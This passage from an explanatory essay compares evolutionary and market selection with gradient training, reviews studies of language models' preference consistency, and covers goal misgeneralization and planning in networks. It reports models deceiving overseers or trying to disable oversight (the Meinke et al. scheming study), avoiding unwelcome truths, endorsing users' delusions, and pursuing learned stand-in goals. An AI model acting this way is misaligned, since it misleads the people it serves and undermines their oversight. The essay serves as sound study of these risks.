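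Blume and Easley point out that the price changes exactly as a single rational learner's estimate would, although neither trader ever changes his mind. Such a learner would start by giving the two forecasts equal odds of being right, then multiply those odds by 3/4 after each head and by 2 after each tail. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, shows that with logarithmic utility, wealth can follow the same equation that evolutionary game theorists use for the spread of successful strategies. Traders' share of wealth grows whenever they gave the outcome a higher probability than the market did.

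The optimist and his opponent are both ideal agents, since each maximizes expected utility given his beliefs. Selection among these traders therefore removes wrong beliefs rather than failures to maximize. In a 1992 model, Blume and Easley even found that traders who maximize utility can lose out to traders whose investment rules do not fit rational choice at all.

### When the better forecaster loses

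A trader who spends less of his wealth can end up richer than one whose beliefs are more accurate. Suppose that before each flip the accurate trader spends 20 percent of his wealth on himself and the optimist spends 5 percent. With the same run of heads and tails, the accurate trader has about 3 percent of the remaining wealth after 50 flips, and a heads ticket costs about 79 cents. As with the firms whose owners took out too much profit, selection favors whoever's wealth grows fastest.

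The result can also fail if markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders can save only by buying a single asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one trader believes it triples it and therefore saves more. The other trader, whose beliefs are accurate, cannot profit from this mistake because no available asset pays off only when the optimist is wrong. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2 percent in ten periods.

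Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and its optimist never learns even though he is wrong every time. But real markets are incomplete too. Nobody can buy a ticket that pays out if a neighbor's restaurant earns less than its owner expected, so people who overestimate their prospects may keep investing in restaurants without losing money to people with more accurate expectations.

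### Influence without wealth

In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) showed that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their wealth is negligible. Economists had generally assumed that such traders stop affecting prices once they have lost their money.

The betting pool shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose traders bet on whether there will be a crash, and the true probability is 1 in 10,000. Accurate traders hold 99.9 percent of the wealth, and a doomsayer who thinks the probability is one half holds the other 0.1 percent. The accurate traders bet so little on a crash that most of the money on that side is the doomsayer's. A ticket that pays $1 in a crash therefore costs 0.06 cents, six times what it should. In this pool the distortion fades, because the doomsayer loses about half of his money in every round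 without a crash. In Kogan and colleagues' model, where total wealth has no upper limit, such influence can last.

A trader can also survive without influencing prices. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on traders who consider a range of probabilities and judge each investment by the worst of them. If such a trader starts with a safe income and the economy as a whole faces no risk, he may refuse every bet. He then keeps his wealth, and the other traders set the prices. *Market Selection* (Ross, Westerfield and colleagues, 2009) found that survival can be neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect on prices, depending on how strongly traders dislike risk. Mistaken traders may therefore still be present when prices are accurate, and they need not be rich for prices to be inaccurate.

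### Rational traders whose totals are inconsistent

Economists often model a whole economy as one "representative agent" who maximizes utility. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that this model can be wrong even if every trader in the economy maximizes utility.

Suppose an orange grower owns 60 oranges and an apple grower owns 60 apples. Both eat only fruit salad. The orange grower always uses two oranges for every apple, and the apple grower uses two apples for every orange. Each wants as much salad as the value of his crop will buy.

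| | Oranges $1, apples $1 | Oranges $2, apples $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Orange grower wants | 40 oranges, 20 apples | 48 oranges, 24 apples |
| Apple grower wants | 20 oranges, 40 apples | 15 oranges, 30 apples |
| Total | 60 oranges, 60 apples | 63 oranges, 54 apples |

Both growers choose consistently, but together they want more oranges when oranges become more expensive. Their totals also violate GARP. At the first prices, they spent $120 on the first total when the second would have cost $117. At the second prices, they chose the second total although the first would have cost no more. The totals are inconsistent because the higher price of oranges makes the orange grower richer and the apple grower poorer, and the two have different tastes.

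Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that, with enough traders, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, as long as it changes smoothly, adds up to what the traders can afford, and stays the same if all prices double. Using a representative agent is justified in special cases, for example if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, because it then doesn't matter who has the dollar. Otherwise, a consistency test on market totals is weak evidence about individuals. The 1,000 random shoppers would probably pass such a test, and these two growers would fail it.

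## Language models tested as choosers

The two fruit growers each chose consistently, but their combined purchases did not fit any single ranking. The choices of one language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece, might not fit a single ranking either. The model draws each piece at random from probabilities it calculates, so it may answer the same question differently each time. It also learned from text by millions of people who disagree with each other.

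Researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times, and the model has no memory of earlier trials. Here, "the model prefers an option" means only that it tends to choose that option. Most of these experiments offer pairs of options without a budget, so they test transitivity rather than GARP.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each of 23 models which of two events the model would prefer, presented each pair in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

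They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each time the model considers an event *x*, it draws a utility at random from a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and it picks the event with the higher draw. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose three events have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should pick the first over the second 84 percent of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 98 percent of the time. In practice the researchers work backward. They look for the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable, then check whether these numbers predict choices that they left out of the fit.

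Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and much less likely to choose in cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of sets of three options, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models, including some that nobody intended, such as placing AI systems above humans.

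The evidence for consistency is strong, but it does not fully support the conclusion about values. The models' answers had no consequences for them. Someone who has read thousands of travel reviews could rank 500 hotels consistently without wanting to stay in any of them, and a model trained on human writing may similarly have learned how people tend to rank events. Combining results from the two presentation orders also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picks whichever event comes first will appear indifferent.

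### Choosing tasks and then doing them

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models perform the tasks they chose, which made the choices more consequential. In one experiment, the models picked between questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and answered their pick. In another, they picked between professional tasks from nine economic sectors and started work, but the researchers stopped them early without warning.

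More capable models again produced fewer cycles. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But some of the weaker models had a strong bias toward one position. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between professional tasks, the odds favored whichever task came first by 257 to 1. Since the order was random, a model with this bias chooses almost at random among the tasks and produces many cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation without them was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

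Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a choice that depends on the order of the options is inconsistent whatever the cause. That describes the behavior fairly, but the trend may arise partly because better models compare both options more carefully, not because their values are more unified.

The researchers also offered models two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. Among the nine models that always reason before they answer, this gap grew strongly with capability. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The researchers estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

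These results serve as an outcome test, and the models fail it for the most obvious currency, usefulness to the user. A model that maximized usefulness should not avoid a question because the truth is unwelcome, or shorten a job because it is dull. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the models' preferences are not easily explained by training objectives.

One example is weaker than the others. Nearly every model's favorite questions were "leisure" questions. The researchers created these by letting models write about anything, then having a language model devise questions that would lead to similar texts. The models may prefer abstract topics, since requests to explain a concept were the next most popular, or they may respond to wording that a language model produced.

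### One ranking or several

Researchers usually treat cycles as noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes took longer to decay. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

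If a model has one ranking and equal noise for every item, its choices must obey a stricter form of transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than chance could explain. They remained in comparisons limited to choices made with the same wording and order.

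A model can violate the stricter condition and still have a single ranking, because Mazeika and colleagues' utility function allows the utilities of some items to vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The model's draws for A and B hardly vary, but those for C have a standard deviation of 5. It then picks A over B almost every time but A over C only 66 percent of the time, which violates the condition.

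Full cycles are better evidence, because either version would produce them only by chance. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. The monkey whose ranking of three foods changed from day to day produced cycles in the same way. In their formula, the probability that the model picks item *i* over item *j* is

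P(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking *k*, θᵢₖ is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and αₖ is how often the model ignores the scores and picks at random. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and tested the formula on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases it predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for isotopes and the runaway car.

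Chawla and colleagues describe language models as a "parliament of thoughts" with plural values, but finding that several rankings fit a model's choices does not by itself show that it has plural values. When asked about the populations of 50 cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B used one main ranking that put Denver 41st and two others that put it third. Denver has only one population, so the model was confused about a fact, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Several rankings of people in the path of a car could also reflect confusion, for instance about what the descriptions of those people imply.

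Switching between rankings also cannot explain all the violations. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the formula reduced to a single ranking, although the earlier test had found significant violations there. Noise that affects related comparisons together is another possible cause, and the researchers could not distinguish it from a mixture of rankings.

### Choices that depend on how researchers ask

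A model that ranks options consistently may still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a customer wanted and asked for the most the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Separately, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another.

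Suppose a model answers that the customer would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $350, and up to $300 for another that costs $280. The first offer leaves the customer $50 better off and the second $20, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model's answer is $60 instead, no pair of dollar values for the two flights fits all of its answers.

The researchers asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and divided the answers into nine groups. For five models, no set of dollar values fitted the answers in any group, even allowing for random variation. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of only four groups, but it also had the largest errors on hotels, so the result doesn't show that it was more consistent. Its answers probably varied more between attempts, which makes inconsistency harder to establish, as in the foraging studies that Pierce and Ollason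 criticized.

With the best-fitting dollar values, the typical remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. The effect on choices was smaller. The two ways of asking produced clearly opposite rankings of the offers in 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Software that only picks a flight could therefore use either method and usually get similar results, but software that relies on the dollar amounts could make large errors. The models were estimating a customer's preferences, so their errors are weak evidence about any goals of their own. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's answers might not fit a single set of values either.

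Language models' rankings of investments are also more stable than the strength of their preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets with different average returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But reordering the assets, or adding a third that was worse than both others, could change how strongly a model preferred one. The hummingbirds' preferences shifted similarly when a poorer flower was available. In the models, adding the third asset mattered mainly when the two original assets were almost equally attractive.

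Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's attitude to risk with one number, β, in the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return and σ its standard deviation. Suppose one asset returns 5 percent on average with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. A chooser takes the safer asset if β is above about 1.7. All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. The researchers also trained one model toward several chosen values of β, and its choices then matched those values closely. Training can therefore produce a chooser that fits a specified utility function, at least for one narrow kind of decision.

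Wording can shift choices too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. A stable utility function could easily account for some of this, because a special treat is a different purchase from a routine one. It less easily explains why the share of premium choices rose by 36 percent when payment came from a gift card rather than a checking account, though people show similar effects.

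### Offering models what they prefer

An animal's preferences affect how hard it works as well as what it chooses. Pigeons, for example, pecked less when each peck earned less food. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences among outcomes also affect their effort.

The researchers first had seven models choose between outcomes, and fitted a utility function for each model by Mazeika and colleagues' method. Each outcome was either a political policy or saving a certain number of people or animals, described by religion, country or species. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices they had left out of the fit. Some predictions were easy, because models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group to saving fewer. But accuracy was still 92 percent for policies, which involve no such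 numbers.

Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

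The researchers used similar comparisons to check whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the work. The table leaves out ties.

| Version A | Version B | Wins for A | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
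| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, but the instruction to try harder clearly did. The models therefore had not already been doing their best, and the judges could notice better work. The instruction also measurably changed the texts, for example by adding an average of 66 words to the reports on technical failures.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. They tested whether the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough, but larger differences in utility did not reliably lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. Preferred outcomes also failed to beat the standard prompt, which the instruction to try harder had beaten easily.

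Animals usually work harder for outcomes they rank higher. The models in this experiment ranked outcomes but did not work harder for the ones they ranked higher. A fitted utility function can therefore predict a model's choices between outcomes very well and still be useless for predicting how well the model will write when one of those outcomes is at stake. This seriously weakens the inference that a model with a troubling ranking will act on it.

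The rankings may still influence what models do outside the original questions. A translator with strong political views may do equally careful work for every client, and developers may have trained models to behave the same way. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Models may also not believe the sponsor is real. They did weaker work when the promised outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore the promise. But developers had probably trained them to reject those outcomes, so the weaker work may be a mild form of refusal. The researchers also told models to focus solely on the task, which may have discouraged them from giving weight to the reward.

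A later study suggests that researchers may predict behavior better by fitting utilities to choices made when goals conflict. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which each player gains by taking more or contributing less, but everyone suffers if all players do so. The study uses a utility function that includes the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. It combines this function with a description of how players fail to maximize it, for example by looking only one round ahead or repeating their last move.

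Preferences measured with standard tests from behavioral economics did not consistently predict how the models played. But when Abels and colleagues fitted their description to one game, it helped predict choices in the others, possibly because the standard tests try to isolate one concern at a time, while the games require players to trade off several. The researchers had told the models what to care about, so the results show more about how models carry out assigned priorities than about what they prefer without instructions.

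### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would keep making mistakes in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by not pursuing any goal consistently. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

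Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Error is the squared bias plus the variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always gives 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, while a model that gives 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an error of 9. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and to software repairs, where they recorded which automated tests the repaired program passed.

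The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led models to reason for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half of the attempts, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

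This does not show that reasoning longer causes scattered answers, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced the share of variance for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also helped, since the average of four independent answers has a quarter of the variance of a single answer.

In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share stayed the same or rose. Hägele and colleagues think the results as a whole suggest that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

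There is good reason to doubt this forecast, because it relies on variance's share of the error, which can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, variance's share rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though the answers scatter less. On the hardest questions, bias did fall faster than variance as the Qwen3 models grew.

The measure also needs a known right answer, so the researchers mostly used exam questions and software repairs. Such tasks give a model little opportunity to pursue another goal. Behavior can also vary while the goal stays constant, as when a burglar tries a different window every night.

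Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies with stronger ones. If the trend in cycles continues, the newer models should rank outcomes more consistently. But stronger models were still inconsistent in their dollar judgments in the summer of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals of the six models Ford and colleagues tested. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models of their time, so their result on effort may not hold for current models.

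There is also evidence that models can pursue a goal persistently. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, models given a goal in their instructions sometimes deceived their overseers or tried to disable oversight to achieve it. This does not look like the result of scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues also allow for consistent errors, which they expect to dominate in capable models if training rewards something other than what the developers intended.

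## Whether the lessons carry over to trained models

The lessons from wasps, bacteria and firms apply to trained models only as far as training resembles the processes that shaped those systems. Large models have billions or more of the numerical settings, called weights, that training adjusts. For every weight, gradient-based training calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score on the current examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps:

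new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the score

### Three selection processes compared

| | Natural selection | Market competition | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Number of surviving offspring | Growth, which depends on profit and on how much of it the owners reinvest | Outputs on tasks that developers choose |
| Strength | Weak where variants differ little in fitness | Often weak, because firms can survive on low profits | Strong for errors that are frequent in training |
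| Steps | One per generation | Few before the industry changes | Thousands to millions of updates |
| Source of changes | Blind mutation | Deliberate change, imitation and mistakes | Calculated adjustment of every weight |
| Conditions | Stable in a flask, seldom elsewhere | Change as firms grow | Mostly stable within a training stage, different in use |
| Designers | None, except in breeding | Managers, investors and regulators | Developers, throughout |

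The largest difference is that training adjusts a network along the gradient, while mutations are random. A small step in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 1/√*N* as much as an equally long step along the gradient, where *N* is the number of weights. With a billion weights, that is about one thirty-thousandth, and half of the random steps make the score worse. Each new version of a network is also identical to the last apart from the adjustment, so training has no counterpart to the sickle-cell gene, whose advantage parents cannot reliably pass on. Both differences should bring a network closer to the best score than selection brings most animals or firms.

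Flat optima remain a problem, though. A mistake made on one training example in 10,000 contributes a ten-thousandth as much to the average gradient as the same mistake made on every example. Training may stop before correcting it, just as selection hardly acts on what fig wasps do in very crowded figs.

Stable conditions help during training, as they helped the bacteria on glycerol, but people then use language models for tasks unlike those in training. Developers can add examples of failures they notice, but they also choose the score and may choose badly. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* gives the example of chatbots that endorse a distressed user's delusions. Such answers fit another aim of training, that users enjoy the conversation.

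Choosing the right unit is easier for a network than for an ant colony. Training adjusts all the weights to improve a single score, so no part of the network can spread at the expense of the rest, as the P supergene does in silver ants. But developers usually train models in several stages with different scores, and what a model learns in one stage may survive the next.

### What selection can force a system to contain

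In 2021, John Wentworth proposed searching for "selection theorems," which would state what kind of agent a selection process must produce in a broad class of environments. He wanted to know what form an agent's goals take, what they are about, and whether the agent has a model of the world. In the betting pool on a biased coin, for example, selection favors traders who act as if they maximized the expected logarithm of their wealth, using accurate probabilities.

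Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about models of the world. They make three assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions, and its choices involve no randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
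- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If *n* is greater than 1, anyone who can observe the agent's choices for enough different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For example, if an agent is only half as successful as the best possible agent at goals with up to 101 sub-goals, and *P* is one half, the estimate is off by at most 0.1.

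The proof uses either-or goals. For example, an agent might face a lever that sometimes opens a door and have to commit in advance to one of two outcomes, either that the door will open at most *k* times in 100 pulls or that it will open more than *k* times. A good agent picks the likelier outcome. If it picks "more than *k*" when *k* is below 70 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 70 or higher, the lever probably works about 70 percent of the time. The lever's reliability can therefore be estimated from the agent's choices, whether or not anything inside the agent resembles a map.

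Richens and colleagues also proved that the main result does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. An agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action, and its choices may still carry no information about the probabilities. Their experiments suggest that the main result is fairly robust. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption. The probability estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

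Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement of competence at every goal with competence on average, and allowed agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. His proofs turn prediction into bets. If an event has probability *p*, the better bet wins with a probability of 1/2 + *m*, where *m* = |*p* − 1/2|. An agent that makes the worse bet a fraction *w* of the time has a regret, or proportional shortfall from the best possible success rate, of

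*δ* = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

If *p* is 0.9 and the agent's regret is 5 percent, it can make the worse bet only about 5.6 percent of the time.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose a robot has to bet on whether a closed door will open. The door will open with probability 0.1 if the robot locked it earlier, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. A robot that doesn't remember whether it locked the door has to bet the same way in both cases, so it averages 50 percent wins across the two cases when 90 percent was possible, a regret of 44 percent (40/90). Any agent with a much lower regret on such bets must keep some record of what it did.

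The necessity depends on the tasks, since, as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, a fig wasp that lays her sons first doesn't need to estimate how many other mothers are present, because that rule works in most figs.

We can learn very little about goals from these theorems. In Richens and colleagues' setup, the experimenter supplies the goal and works out the agent's model of the environment from its choices. Finding an unknown goal is the reverse problem, and it generally requires watching the agent in several environments, because different goals can lead to the same behavior in a single environment. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could satisfy every assumption of the theorem and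 still have no goal until someone gives it one.

### The coherence argument

An older argument does aim at goals. It extends the story of the person who pays three cents to get back the pear they started with:

1. An agent whose preferences are inconsistent will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. An agent that never accepts such a series acts as if it maximized expected utility.
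3. Training penalizes certain losses and therefore removes them.
4. Therefore, well-trained systems act as if they maximized expected utility.

People worried about AI often add a fifth step, which is that such a system will pursue its goal single-mindedly in new situations.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to step 5 in 2018. He pointed out that a robot that only twitches also maximizes a utility function, one that assigns 1 to any history in which it twitches exactly as it did and 0 to all others. If utility can depend on entire histories, every behavior maximizes some utility function, so step 4 predicts nothing. For example, the person with the pear may simply enjoy trading. Shah's objection resembles the complaint that a modeler can always rescue the model of the bird and its two bushes by changing the currency the bird is assumed to maximize.

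The argument needs a further assumption about what the agent cares about. It works better if the agent values a resource like money only for what it can buy, because wasting the resource is then a loss by the agent's own standard. Shah accepts that coherence arguments can be useful with such an assumption. Wentworth thinks the existing theorems have serious problems in their hidden assumptions, especially when applied to people, but that better theorems could avoid these problems. In training, time and computing power may play the role of money, since a network that wastes them often scores worse. Networks are therefore likely to be somewhat consistent in how they use those resources, but we can't infer from this what they use them for.

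The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked step 2 in 2023. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Consider someone who has no preference between a concert ticket and a theater ticket, and still has none when $10 is added to either one. They might trade the concert ticket plus $10 for the theater ticket, and then the theater ticket for the concert ticket alone. Neither trade looks bad, but they have lost $10. They can always avoid such losses by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down or given up, even though no single utility function represents their preferences.

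Wentworth and David Lorell argued the same year that such gaps tend to close. An agent with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose two members expect one of two equally likely offers. Under the first, one member gains 10 and the other loses 1, and the second does the reverse. Whichever offer arrives, the member who would lose vetoes it. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect to gain 4.5, and the committee becomes more like a single agent. This shows that there can be pressure toward complete preferences, but only if such offers arise in training and the system can commit itself in advance.

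Markets are another reason to doubt step 2. When the orange grower and the apple grower trade at the price that balances supply and demand, no further trade could make one better off without making the other worse off. Yet no single utility function fits their combined purchases at different prices.

Step 3 seems to me the weakest for current models. Training removes inconsistencies that lower the training score, and nobody trains language models by offering them circular trades. Larger models make circular choices less often, but even strong ones gave dollar judgments that fit no single set of values. We would expect this if consistency came from learning to do particular tasks well rather than from a general pressure against being exploited.

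### Planning inside a network

The best evidence from mechanism tests comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions bring. The network's designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure.

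First, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity at each square and predict which way, if any, the player would next push a box off that square. These probes did much better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had computed something about its future moves.

As these predictions developed, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. When a route ran into a problem, the network often replaced it with a longer one that worked. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves.

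Finally, they altered the network's internal activity to see whether its behavior would change. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route. They then added activity patterns, taken from the probes, that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the puzzle by the long route when they intervened in its last layer.

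| Route | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Player's walk | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the procedure in a similar network. Groups of units store the planned direction of movement at each square, and connections between them extend a path one square at a time. These connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative activity that travels back along a path and erases its last few steps, so that another path can take over. When the researchers strengthened the connections by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kind of structure in four other separately trained networks.

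These networks pass a mechanism test that salmon would fail, so selection for reward alone can produce a system that represents where the boxes should go and works out how to get them there. But planning is easier for these networks to learn because their layout mirrors the grid and they process each position several times before they move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. We also can't tell from the experiments what such a network would pursue outside the game.

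### Learned stand-in goals

A network can learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. In the best-known example, from Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skillfully avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates their definition as two conditions: the agent's behavior must look more like that of an agent with a goal than one without, and it must earn little of the intended reward, though Langosco and colleagues never formally specified how little.

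Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved when ordinary training allows goal misgeneralization. For example, suppose a mouse scores 1 if it finds the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages 0.99, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best score may produce this mouse. If people later use it in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere 90 percent of the time, it averages 0.1.

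In general, the danger exists if the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training allows. This is the flat optimum again, because moving to the corner barely reduces training performance. The theorem shows only that such a result is possible, not which of several nearly equal solutions training tends to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied a remedy. An adversary repeatedly picks the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, and training minimizes that shortfall:

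minimize over policies *π* the largest value, over mazes *θ*, of [best score in *θ* − score of *π* in *θ*]

A mouse that ignores the cheese soon faces mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. If training gets within 0.01 of the minimum, the mouse's average score will be within 0.01 of the best in any mixture of these mazes. In experiments, methods based on this idea avoided the stand-in goal more often than standard training, but not always.

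The guarantee holds only if developers can generate the revealing situations and score them correctly. This is easy for a model that looks for cheese in a maze, but much harder for one that advises thousands of businesses, because developers may not know which situations would separate good advice from advice that merely sounds good.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked what agents pursue when training does not settle which goal they should learn. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, 96 of them on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

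The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, since nothing in training had rewarded consistency between unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Reversing the order of two objects with a shared feature could significantly change what an agent preferred.

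This result is a problem for an idealized agent model that assumes agents maximize the final training score. Such a model would give the same prediction for two agents with the same final task, even though their earlier training made them prefer different things. The result also means that passing a consistency test doesn't show that training has instilled the intended goal. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but developers also train language models in stages, so the order of those stages may matter in a similar way.

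### Reasoning from evolution to training

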